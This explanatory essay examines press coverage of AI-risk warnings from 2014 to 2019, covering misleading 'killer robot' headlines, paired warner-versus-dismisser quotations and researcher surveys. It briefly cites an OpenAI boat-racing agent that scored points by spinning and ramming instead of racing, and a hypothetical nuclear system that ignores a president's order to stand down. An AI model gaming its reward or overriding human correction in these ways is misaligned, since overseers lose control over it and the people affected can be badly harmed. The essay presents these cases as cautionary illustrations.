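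Lurid headlines were not always misleading. The *Mirror* reported Hawking's supposed claim that "racist killer robots could be used in vicious ethnic cleansing campaigns". Calling the robots racist is silly, but "could be used" allows for a human user, and the letter did mention ethnic cleansing. The headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking* was more misleading. It urged readers to terminate killer robots "before they terminate us", but the article described an arms race between nations, as the letter did. *Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity (So Let's Stop That From Happening, OK?)* (2015), from the Boston public radio station WBUR, introduced an interview with Toby Walsh, an AI professor campaigning for the ban. The signatories had warned of assassinations, oppression and war, but had not mentioned human extinction.

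ABC News turned a warning about competition between armies into one about weapons that think for themselves. The letter's signatories believed that "a military AI arms race would not be beneficial for humanity". The ABC article, *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots* (Newcomb, 2015), quoted the last six words but applied them to "weapons with a mind of their own". The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) had an accurate headline, but it opened with the "murderous aims of Skynet" and brought in Hawking's old remark about the end of the human race.

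Reporters had some excuse for writing about "killer robots", because campaigners against autonomous weapons had themselves adopted the phrase, which was memorable and made their cause easy to explain. But the phrase soon spread to AI risks of every kind, and the *New York Times* later used it in a headline about Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg over AI in general. A reader who had learned that Musk was afraid of killer robots could sensibly conclude that a weapons treaty would settle the matter, though such a treaty would do nothing about a civilian system with a badly chosen goal.

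### Facebook's chatbots

In the summer of 2017 a story about misbehaving machines spread that no warning from Musk or Hawking had prompted. Researchers at Facebook had built chatbots that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. They trained the bots on human conversations, then let them practise and rewarded them for good deals. When two bots learned by bargaining with each other, their English turned into repetitive strings of words, because they got no reward for keeping it readable. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training.

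By the end of July, British newspapers including the *Independent* and the *Telegraph* were reporting that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language. The experiment used programs, not robots, and the researchers had not shut them down in a panic. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the experiment, objected that researchers change experiment settings all the time, and that AI researchers were already familiar with programs developing their own ways of communicating.

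The bots gave up ordinary English as they pursued a deal, because their score depended on the deal and not on the language they used. This was a mundane, harmless example of the problem Russell described, but the headlines suggested a conspiracy between machines.

### Opinion writers who answered the wrong argument

News reporters had a few hours and a press release to work from. Opinion writers who set out to refute the warnings had time to read Bostrom, but some still argued against a position he didn't hold.

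Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his admirers "abound in the media". One of his examples was a Business Insider article from January 2015 that gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots would one day kill everyone. But Brundage's main objection was about timing. Musk and Gates were warning that making such systems safe might take decades, so research should begin early. Opinion writers responded as though the two had predicted that the machines were nearly here, and cited the limits of current AI to refute them.

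Brundage set out several better objections. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because he saw intelligence as many separate skills with no one place to improve them all. Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop machines from becoming much cleverer than people. Both objections address Bostrom's argument rather than the idea of an evil robot.

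The science writer Michael Chorost argued in *Slate* in 2016 that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all", and so could not act against human interests. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that a program needs no feelings to pursue a goal. Microsoft Office does not care about spelling, but it marks misspelled words. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, won because its designers had built it to win. Chorost may have been right that wanting, in the everyday sense, requires feeling, but the argument of those warning about AI never relied on that sense of the word.

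Chorost also expected an AI to develop morals because people would punish it for behaving badly. This was a fairer challenge because it addressed what would restrain a machine if it had goals. Conn answered that punishment might only teach a clever machine to avoid getting caught.

Conn also complained about a second *Slate* article, in which Adam Elkus criticised Russell for treating human values as a technical problem and neglecting to ask whose values a machine should follow. Conn said that Elkus had relied on excerpts from a single interview, and that Russell regularly raised this question in his talks. If so, Elkus had misrepresented Russell, but had not confused misalignment with a robot revolt. Conn was defending an ally of the institute, but acknowledged that *Slate* had published a reasonable interview with Russell two days later.

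The clearest case of answering the wrong argument is HuffPost's *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI. Here's Why*, which a contributor posted on the site's open blogging platform, where writers didn't need an editor's approval. The contributor wrote that Musk and Hawking feared a conscious machine that would reflect on the pointlessness of human beings and decide to exterminate them, and replied that a computer cannot be conscious. The contributor then admitted that the two men "also" worried about a machine with no consciousness, which might be told to reduce carbon dioxide and do it by destroying industry and then people. This second scenario was the argument that people warning about AI were actually making. The contributor called it improbable and said that engineers could prevent it by making AI systems safe. Russell also thought that engineers might solve the problem, and he wanted them to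 start working on it for that reason.

### The warners' own words

Musk himself introduced the image of a demon in October 2014, when he said that people building AI were "summoning the demon". He then described the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control it, and added, "Doesn't work out." In context, the remark is about overconfidence, and it fits Russell's point that a powerful machine may be hard to correct once it is running. But a demon is conscious and evil, so anyone who heard only the famous phrase would pick up two of the three misconceptions from someone warning about AI. The magazine Dazed quoted the whole passage, mentioned *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and joked that it was time to stockpile weapons for the coming war.

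Hawking was sometimes careless in the same way. In the Cambridge speech that RT reported, he also said that AI might develop "a will of its own", which sounds more like a rebellion than a difference in goals. Even a careful example could sound like a horror film. Brundage quoted Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had suggested that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The machine in this example follows its instructions without malice, but an editor who wanted a frightening headline could have used Armstrong's words unchanged.

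The language of the people giving the warnings therefore made the mistake easier, but it doesn't fully explain it. Hawking spoke to King about goals, and the headline still used the word "rebellion". Tegmark was just as explicit in an interview about his 2017 book *Life 3.0* for the Otago Daily Times' *Smarter than us*. He blamed Hollywood for having "got us worrying about the wrong thing" and rejected the fear of machines turning conscious and evil. When *Scientific American* published extracts from a conversation with him, it titled them *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* and added a stock picture of a robot arm.

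The Future of Life Institute also benefited from the attention. Galef's notice announcing the January letter listed the CNET and BBC reports as sample coverage but did not mention their headlines. A few weeks later, in *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) told supporters that media outlets around the world had featured the letter, listed both reports again, and announced Musk's $10 million. By then Krakovna had told Popular Science how much the coverage alarmed her.

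## What happened when reporters paired one warner with one dismisser?

When Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk or Bill Gates warned about AI, many reporters looked for a second opinion from someone who built AI systems for a living. In the standard article that resulted, a famous outsider predicted catastrophe and a working researcher, such as Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, dismissed the worry.

Gates commented on AI on Reddit in January 2015. The same day, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that he thought AI would eventually pose an existential threat. It added that, "ironically enough", Microsoft's own head of research, Eric Horvitz, had recently dismissed doomsday scenarios as science fiction. The Week's *Bill Gates* also paired the two men and quoted Horvitz at greater length. Horvitz acknowledged that some people feared losing control of certain kinds of intelligence, but said, "I fundamentally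 don't think that's going to happen."

Horvitz's and Gates's views were closer than this pairing suggests. Horvitz was confident because he thought people would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use, so he was predicting that they would take precautions. He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter by the day of its release, according to CSER, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark acknowledged his feedback on the research document that accompanied it. The two men may well have disagreed about the odds of disaster, but Horvitz, whom reporters cast as the dismisser, publicly supported research on making AI systems do what people want.

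### AFP's seven experts

Some reporters did more than pair a warner with one opponent. On 6 December 2014, four days after Hawking's warning, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published *Artificial intelligence*, in which Ingham and Mollard (2014) quoted seven other people and told readers that the experts were divided.

| Person quoted | Position | What the person spoke about |
|---|---|---|
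| Stephen Hawking | Physicist, Cambridge | Full AI could end the human race |
| Daniela Cerqui | Anthropologist, Lausanne | People are gradually handing responsibility for human life to machines |
| Nick Bostrom | Director of a programme on future technology, Oxford | The threat is not immediate, but there will be "significant existential risks" |
| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher, Oxford | Past predictions of when AI would arrive have failed |
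| Jean-Gabriel Ganascia | AI expert and moral philosopher, Paris | Hawking has no evidence for his claim |
| Mathieu Lafourcade | AI language specialist, Montpellier | The warning is "a little apocalyptic" |
| Allan Tucker | Senior lecturer in computer science, Brunel | People still direct today's robots, and a drive to survive is hard to build |
| Tony Cohn | Professor of automated reasoning, Leeds | Full AI is still many decades away |

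This was much better than a single pair of quotations, because readers could see a range of views and the reasons for some of them. But the three people who agreed there was a danger were a physicist, an anthropologist and a philosopher, while nearly all the AI specialists disagreed. A reader could easily have concluded that people who worked on AI were not worried. Stuart Russell was an obvious person to call, since he had written a newspaper article on the subject with Hawking that May, according to a University of Nottingham blog.

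Only Ganascia and Lafourcade clearly rejected Hawking's warning. Cohn was talking about the date, and Bostrom could have accepted "many decades" without changing his mind about the danger. Tucker came closest to addressing the misalignment argument. He thought evolution had given people a motive to survive and that engineers would find it very hard to build one into a machine. Nobody in the report gave Russell's reply, that the motive would arise without anyone building it in.

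Ingham and Mollard put Armstrong on the wrong side. They took his remark about dates from one of his books and placed it among the experts who "cautioned against alarmism", which made him seem something like a dismisser. But Armstrong was a colleague of Bostrom's, and the Future of Life Institute's reading list includes an article whose headline has him calling AI an "extinction risk" to humanity. He could believe this and also believe that forecasters had a terrible record.

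### Celebrities against "genuine" researchers

In early 2015 several American writers used the pairing to argue that celebrities were afraid of AI but the people who understood it were not.

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) appeared within days of Gates's comments. Its writer mocked Gates, Musk and Hawking as an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team" and then presented four people from the field: LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested. Unlike most reporters, the writer explained his choice of sources, saying he had picked them for their experience with machine learning and not for opinions they had already published.

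But the writer concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future". Four people at three organisations are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and he himself reported that Bengio had not ruled out a future danger. All four are also on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories to its open letter, alongside Musk and Hawking.

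*Fortune* divided people into two camps even more explicitly. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, summarised the fears of Gates, Hawking and Musk, wrote "That's one camp", and introduced another that thought the worries were overblown. He quoted five of its members, but they were not all talking about the same thing.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, argued that commentators exaggerate how many jobs machines will take. Deborah Johnson, who taught ethics to engineers at the University of Virginia, discussed who is responsible when a military drone fires. Neither mentioned superintelligence. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that AI might crash the economy or shut down power grids and wanted researchers to take this seriously, but he dismissed the idea of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us".

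The fourth was Horvitz, quoted making the same remark The Week had used. Only Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the AI company Numenta, flatly denied the danger. He said there was "no existential threat" in the coming decades and that people could easily change direction if one appeared. This was a real disagreement with Russell, who thought changing direction might be difficult once a capable machine was running. Sherman could have built a useful article around it, but he gave Hawkins one paragraph between an economist and Horvitz.

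Littman's sentence about computers waking up appeared again that May in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), by Ramez Naam, a writer who had once managed AI researchers at Microsoft. The Libertarian Republic, a political website, also carried Naam's article. Polhemus (2015) then announced that appearance on the blog of Littman's own department, in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, and repeated the sentence. A reader who saw it in several places might have thought that many researchers were saying this, although it came from a single remark by one researcher.

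Naam's other three experts were LeCun, Ng and Oren Etzioni. In the passage Naam quoted, from an interview with Popular Science's writer, LeCun said only that most people who worry about a superintelligent machine removing its safeguards are not AI researchers. He did not say there whether it could happen. Naam quoted Ng on consciousness, which the misalignment argument does not require. Etzioni objected that a clever machine would not necessarily create its own goals, but Russell and Bostrom were worried about the goals that people would give the machine.

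### Musk against Zuckerberg

The best-known pairing was Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, neither of whom was an AI researcher. In July 2017, Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" during a live broadcast from his back garden. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited."

The quarrel had begun in private. According to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* in the *New York Times*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in November 2014 with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives. They tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. LeCun recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla.

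The two men were arguing about somewhat different things. Musk wanted the industry to think about unintended consequences before it released powerful technology. Zuckerberg thought that panicking so early could hold back self-driving cars and better health care. Someone could agree with both by favouring research on the dangers and opposing panic.

Metz opened a broader article with the feud. He described a March 2018 debate between the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the writer Sam Harris at a private conference in Palm Springs. Harris said competition between developers might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks answered. Etzioni then took the stage and argued for three minutes that current systems were too limited to justify so much worry. He said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that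 among AI scientists the case for worrying now was "very much a fringe argument".

Metz also quoted AI scientists who did not fit this description. Bart Selman of Cornell said of powerful new systems that "we cannot understand their impact". Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, thought Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme. He wanted researchers to use the quiet years to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come". This was one of the most informative quotations in the article, because Hassabis ran a leading laboratory and belonged to neither camp. It appeared near the end of the article, under a headline about a fight over killer robots.

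The article also contained a small example of misalignment. OpenAI, a laboratory Musk had helped to found, had trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Yet when Metz summarised Musk's fear near the beginning, he wrote that clever machines "could turn against us" and referred readers to *The Terminator* and two other films.

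### Scott Alexander's list

In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He thought critics kept raising the standard for whose concern counted. When he became interested in the subject in about 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people told him no real expert believed in it. He accused Naam, Popular Science and the website Fusion of relying on "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers" without mentioning that others disagreed.

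He was right that the same names kept returning. LeCun, Ng and Littman all appeared in Naam's article, and LeCun also appeared in *Popular Science*, Ng in *Fusion* and Littman in *Fortune*. The complaint does not apply to AFP, whose reporters found several European academics the American writers had not used.

Alexander responded with his own list, restricted to full professors at good universities who had many highly cited papers, and to respected scientists at big companies. They had to work on AI and machine learning, and to have spoken out strongly more than once about a coming singularity, extreme danger from superintelligent AI, or both. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict what follows.) He also included some people who had said only that the subject was important and deserved more study.

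The list named ten living researchers, starting with Russell, and then two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said that the risks would begin to matter in practice once machines passed human level, which he expected in the mid-2020s. Richard Sutton had co-written the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. He had told a conference that future AI systems "will not be under our control" and that people who made superintelligent slaves would have "superintelligent adversaries".

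Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but it cannot show how many were, because he looked specifically for people who were worried. Katja Grace, who ran surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that a good collection of quotations can show that worry is "no longer a fringe view", but that readers don't know how many other researchers there are or why these particular quotations reached them.

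Alexander's list also included people who were not really warners, because having a view on the singularity was enough to qualify. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed them as its "evolutionary heirs". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, thought that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years and found the implications hard to think about. Alexander could have answered Naam without these people, since he still had Russell, Legg, Sutton and a few others.

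Alexander also worried that his list would give the false impression of a big controversy in which "believers" and "skeptics" attacked each other. In his reading, the skeptics argued that nobody was close to human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leading warners did too. He thought both skeptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem without any panic.

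He had some good evidence. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far away, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Horvitz had told NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance of disaster was small. Viktoriya Krakovna summarised the article for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) and concluded that researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

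That is fairly easy to agree on, and it does not settle how much research is worthwhile or how urgently anyone should do it. Alexander acknowledged serious differences over whether people could deal with the problem when it arrived, or whether machines might improve too suddenly for that. The scene in Palm Springs three years later also did not fit well with his picture of calm scientists who avoided name-calling. Scientists did disagree, though paired quotations could exaggerate how much.

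### What critics meant by false balance

Critics of these articles had several faults in mind, each of which needs a different remedy. A reporter can give equal weight to camps of very unequal size, match people whose credentials differ, or quote two people who are answering different questions.

None of these articles gave readers reliable numbers on how many researchers belonged to each camp, so readers could not tell from them whether the camps were unequal. If Etzioni was right that worry was a fringe position among AI scientists, an article with one warner and one dismisser gave the warner far too much weight, much as American newspapers had done with climate sceptics. If a large share of researchers were seriously concerned, the same article might have been roughly fair. An article with three celebrities on one side and five researchers on the other could mislead in the opposite direction.

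The mismatch of credentials is easier to see, and both sides complained about it for opposite reasons. Dismissers thought the press was giving a platform to people who did not understand AI. The robotics law expert Ryan Calo said in The Irish Times (2017) that claims of a coming AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, with "no formal training in the field". The sociologist Vassilis Galanos made a similar argument in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), after tracing the warnings from 2014 to 2018. Galanos called these prestigious outsiders "expanding experts", found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate, and tracked the outsiders' influence on policy documents in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

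Alexander complained that qualified people were warning about AI and reporters did not call them. Both complaints can be true. A newspaper that quotes Musk and never Russell gives the warning more publicity than an unknown professor would attract, but also makes it look like something only outsiders believe. Quoting Russell would have addressed both complaints.

It is also unclear which credentials matter. People who build AI systems know what current systems can do, but that does not make them good at predicting what later ones will do. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote for the World Economic Forum that AI scientists are not experts in long-term forecasting and that their record is mixed at best. Metz gave the example of LeCun, who said that a program able to beat a professional Go player was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later, in January 2016, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had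 beaten one. But this is no reason to trust Hawking or Musk instead, since neither had a better record.

### Ng and the population of Mars

Ng's comparison with Mars is the clearest case of people answering different questions. He made it in an interview with Fusion, which Siegel (2015) shared on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February in *The case against killer robots*. The reporter asked whether Ng expected conscious AI in 40 years, and Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In the version now on Splinter, under the same title, the reporter then tells readers to notice "that he didn't actually answer the question".

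Ng said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in hundreds of years, and overpopulation might then become a serious problem, he said, but working on it now would not be productive. He added that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far away for him to know how to work on it.

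Reporters could pair a dismissal with a warning from Musk or Bostrom and make it look as though one man expected disaster soon and the other did not. But the case for starting safety research early did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making it safe would take several decades.

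The Future of Life Institute's guide to myths about AI blamed the press for exaggerating the disagreement and offered Gates and Ng as examples. Someone who has read about Gates only in a British tabloid may believe he thinks superintelligence is imminent, and someone who knows only Ng's line about Mars may believe he doesn't care about safety, though he does.

The Gates example is convincing because he had put the danger decades away. The Ng example is less convincing, because the guide gives no evidence that he was concerned about safety and reduces his disagreement with the warners to a difference over dates. Ng also said that he could not see how to do anything useful yet. Two people could agree that superintelligence is a century away and still disagree about whether useful work is possible now, so the Mars remark contained a real objection, which Russell took seriously enough to answer.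 It was a poor objection to misalignment, though, because Ng was talking about software that turns "evil".

People other than reporters also flattened Ng's position. Someone posted the passage to an online forum used by people worried about AI, under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly" AI). The post included his remark that the problem might be real in hundreds of years, so readers could see that he hadn't ruled it out. A year after the interview, he was still putting nearer problems first. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported from a conference that Ng wasn't concerned about killer robots but expected AI to take people's jobs.

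### Too much attention for a fringe fear?

Many dismissers thought the press had the opposite bias and covered the warnings too heavily in the first place. Popular Science had already described researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as an "extreme minority". If that was true, a reporter who quoted one dismisser for every warner still gave the warners far too much weight.

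Some AI researchers thought the coverage did harm. Bengio said in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public and might drive away investors and students. He also feared that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers. His field was suddenly on the front page alongside pictures of killer androids, and these concerns were reasonable even if the long-term danger was real.

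An essay in The Conversation, published after Hawking's Cambridge speech in October 2016, questioned the motives behind the warnings. It argued that predictions of doom flattered technology executives, who could imagine that their work would end history, and brought funding to the academics who studied the threat. It described the real dangers as economic and social, especially the loss of jobs. Such motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they do not make it false. Dismissers had interests too, since several ran AI laboratories and companies that needed investors and public goodwill.

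The same essay shows how hard it was to dismiss the subject completely. It argued that AI would fail through incompetence, not malice, and gave the example of a system in charge of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A reactor accident causes a power failure, which the system mistakes for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the system decides that someone is forcing him to say this and launches the missiles. Everyone dies because a machine followed its programming and ignored a human who tried to stop it, which is the kind of failure Russell warned about.

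Dismissers had a stronger case against the amount of attention AI risk received than against the idea itself. Musk could get a headline for a single tweet, while a careful argument about unemployment or biased software had to compete for space. This complaint was about how newspapers choose subjects, so a sceptical quotation at the end of an article would not have answered it.

### The case for quoting both sides

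Reporters had a decent defence for pairing a warner with a dismisser. When Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end the human race, newspapers were going to report it, and quoting someone who disagreed was better than printing his claim alone. Leaving out either side would have misrepresented the field.

A blogger on the economics site Econlib went further and argued that the disagreement was itself important news. Journalists could list many very smart people who were worried about AI and many who were not. He compared this to the minimum wage, on which economists also disagree, and took such splits as a sign that nobody knows enough to say who is right. If the same was true of a threat to human existence, he wrote, "then I'm very worried". On this view, a well-reported disagreement should alarm readers more than it reassures them, because it means experts cannot rule the danger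 out.

The argument has the same weakness as Alexander's list. A large enough field can supply a long list of people on each side even when nine out of ten agree. But reporters covering AI had no settled body of evidence to defer to, and the dispute was about machines that did not exist, so declaring a winner was riskier than quoting both sides.

Bengio's change of mind supports them. In 2015 Popular Science presented him as one of the genuine researchers who knew better than Gates. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that AI researchers "disagree among themselves" about what will happen, and that governments should guard against even the possibility of "creating monsters that could turn against humans".

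## What did AI researchers think at the time?

Several groups surveyed AI researchers between 2012 and 2019, though some of them did not ask about danger. In a survey, the same questions go to everyone in a defined group, including people no journalist would think of calling. A reporter could not learn what most AI researchers believed by calling a few of them or reading Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers on Slate Star Codex.

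### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom drew on a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent out in 2012 and 2013. It concerned high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

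On average, respondents gave a probability of 18% to an "extremely bad" outcome, 13% to an "on balance bad" one, and a combined 52% to the two good outcomes. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) added the two bad figures together and reported a chance of about one in three that things would turn out badly. These percentages are averages of the probabilities the experts gave, not the share of experts who expected each outcome.

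The averages also depend heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, which gave quite different answers:

| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
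| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

Of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a small specialism at the time whose members wanted to build human-level AI directly. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups of respondents had attended. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who campaigned against autonomous weapons, reported his own survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading experts, and thought that specialists in general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early.

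The most-cited authors are therefore the best guide to what established AI researchers thought, although only 29 of them answered. Their 8% probability of an existential catastrophe is less than half the headline figure but still substantial. Their answers alone give no reason to conclude that leading researchers dismissed the danger.

Researchers had also disagreed about the risk long before the news coverage. Müller and Bostrom cited a 1972 poll in which the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

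### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's figures and arranged a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

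Eighty Fellows, or 41%, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never". Walsh listed Rodney Brooks and the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton among those who took part.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but he had asked the Fellows when it would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He inferred that they saw no threat by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5% of the answers.

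Stuart Russell was one of the 80 respondents. He had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI risk as evidence that experts were not worried. In their response in MIT Technology Review, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe added that Bostrom would also have chosen a distant date, since he thought the median dates in his own surveys were too early. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. They noted that more than half of the most-cited AI authors in Bostrom's surveys had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

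Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll did not support Etzioni's headline. They suggested that he could just as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable, but that would also have been an exaggeration, because someone can pick a date for an event without thinking it inevitable. The 20 people who answered "never" presumably saw no danger from superintelligence. The poll does not show how many of the other 60 agreed with Russell and how many with Etzioni.

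Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by his data. His position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that the danger was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. He and Russell disagreed mostly about how soon to start working on it.

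Other outlets reported the poll without this distinction. Nature World News (2016) mentioned it after a remark about "the threat of a robot uprising" and presented it as a reason some scientists doubted that AI would do harm. BioEdge, a bioethics website, asked whether readers would live long enough for a superintelligent AI to enslave them, and added a joke about Skynet. Etzioni had asked when machines would become smarter than people, but both sites reported the answer in articles about whether machines would turn against people.

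### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Between Etzioni's poll and his article, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked a larger group directly about danger. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

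Respondents again assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At least half of respondents therefore gave the worst outcome a chance of 5% or more. The 5% figure covers every route to an extremely bad outcome, including deliberate misuse, so it is not an estimate of the risk from misalignment.

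A separate set of questions asked respondents about misalignment, using Russell's own argument rather than a newspaper's version of it. Respondents read an extract from a short statement of the problem that he had written in reply to Jaron Lanier's essay on Edge. In the extract, Russell says that the concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" and then sets out the misalignment argument, including the example of King Midas. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording.

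Seventy per cent of respondents thought the argument pointed at a problem that was at least moderately important: 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. Another 19% said the problem was real but unimportant, and 11% said it was not a real problem.

Respondents answered differently when asked about priorities. Only 8% thought that working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 28% thought it equally valuable and 63% less valuable. Only 26% considered the problem easier than others in the field, so perceived ease does not generally explain the low priority. Many probably agreed with Andrew Ng that the danger was too distant for useful work.

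Grace and her team also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted more of it and 12% wanted less. This is weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than it may appear, because the team defined safety research broadly. Their examples included making machine learning systems easier to understand and studying policies to spread the benefits of AI, so a researcher who worried only about unreliable medical software could also have wanted more safety research.

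One of the more dramatic ideas in Bostrom's book was that machines doing their own research might set off a runaway acceleration. Half of the respondents also thought this argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% thought it was likely.

In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists when machines would be able to do most human jobs. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. He did not ask about danger. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put a question much like Grace's to researchers who had published at later editions of the same two conferences, and 524 of 2,652 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives their median probability of an extremely bad outcome as 2%. Grace's survey of a similar group, less than three years earlier, had found 5%. Even 2% is a very large probability for human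 extinction, though either figure would be small for most purposes.

### Five per cent as good news

The 2016 survey attracted an unusual amount of press attention after the paper appeared in 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* (Expert Survey on Progress in AI) lists 23 outlets and blogs that discussed it. Most summarised the results, often emphasising the 5% chance of a catastrophe, the likely effects of automation on the economy, and the finding that researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those who had studied in North America. *Newsweek* also discussed a universal basic income, and the BBC described robots that fold clothes.

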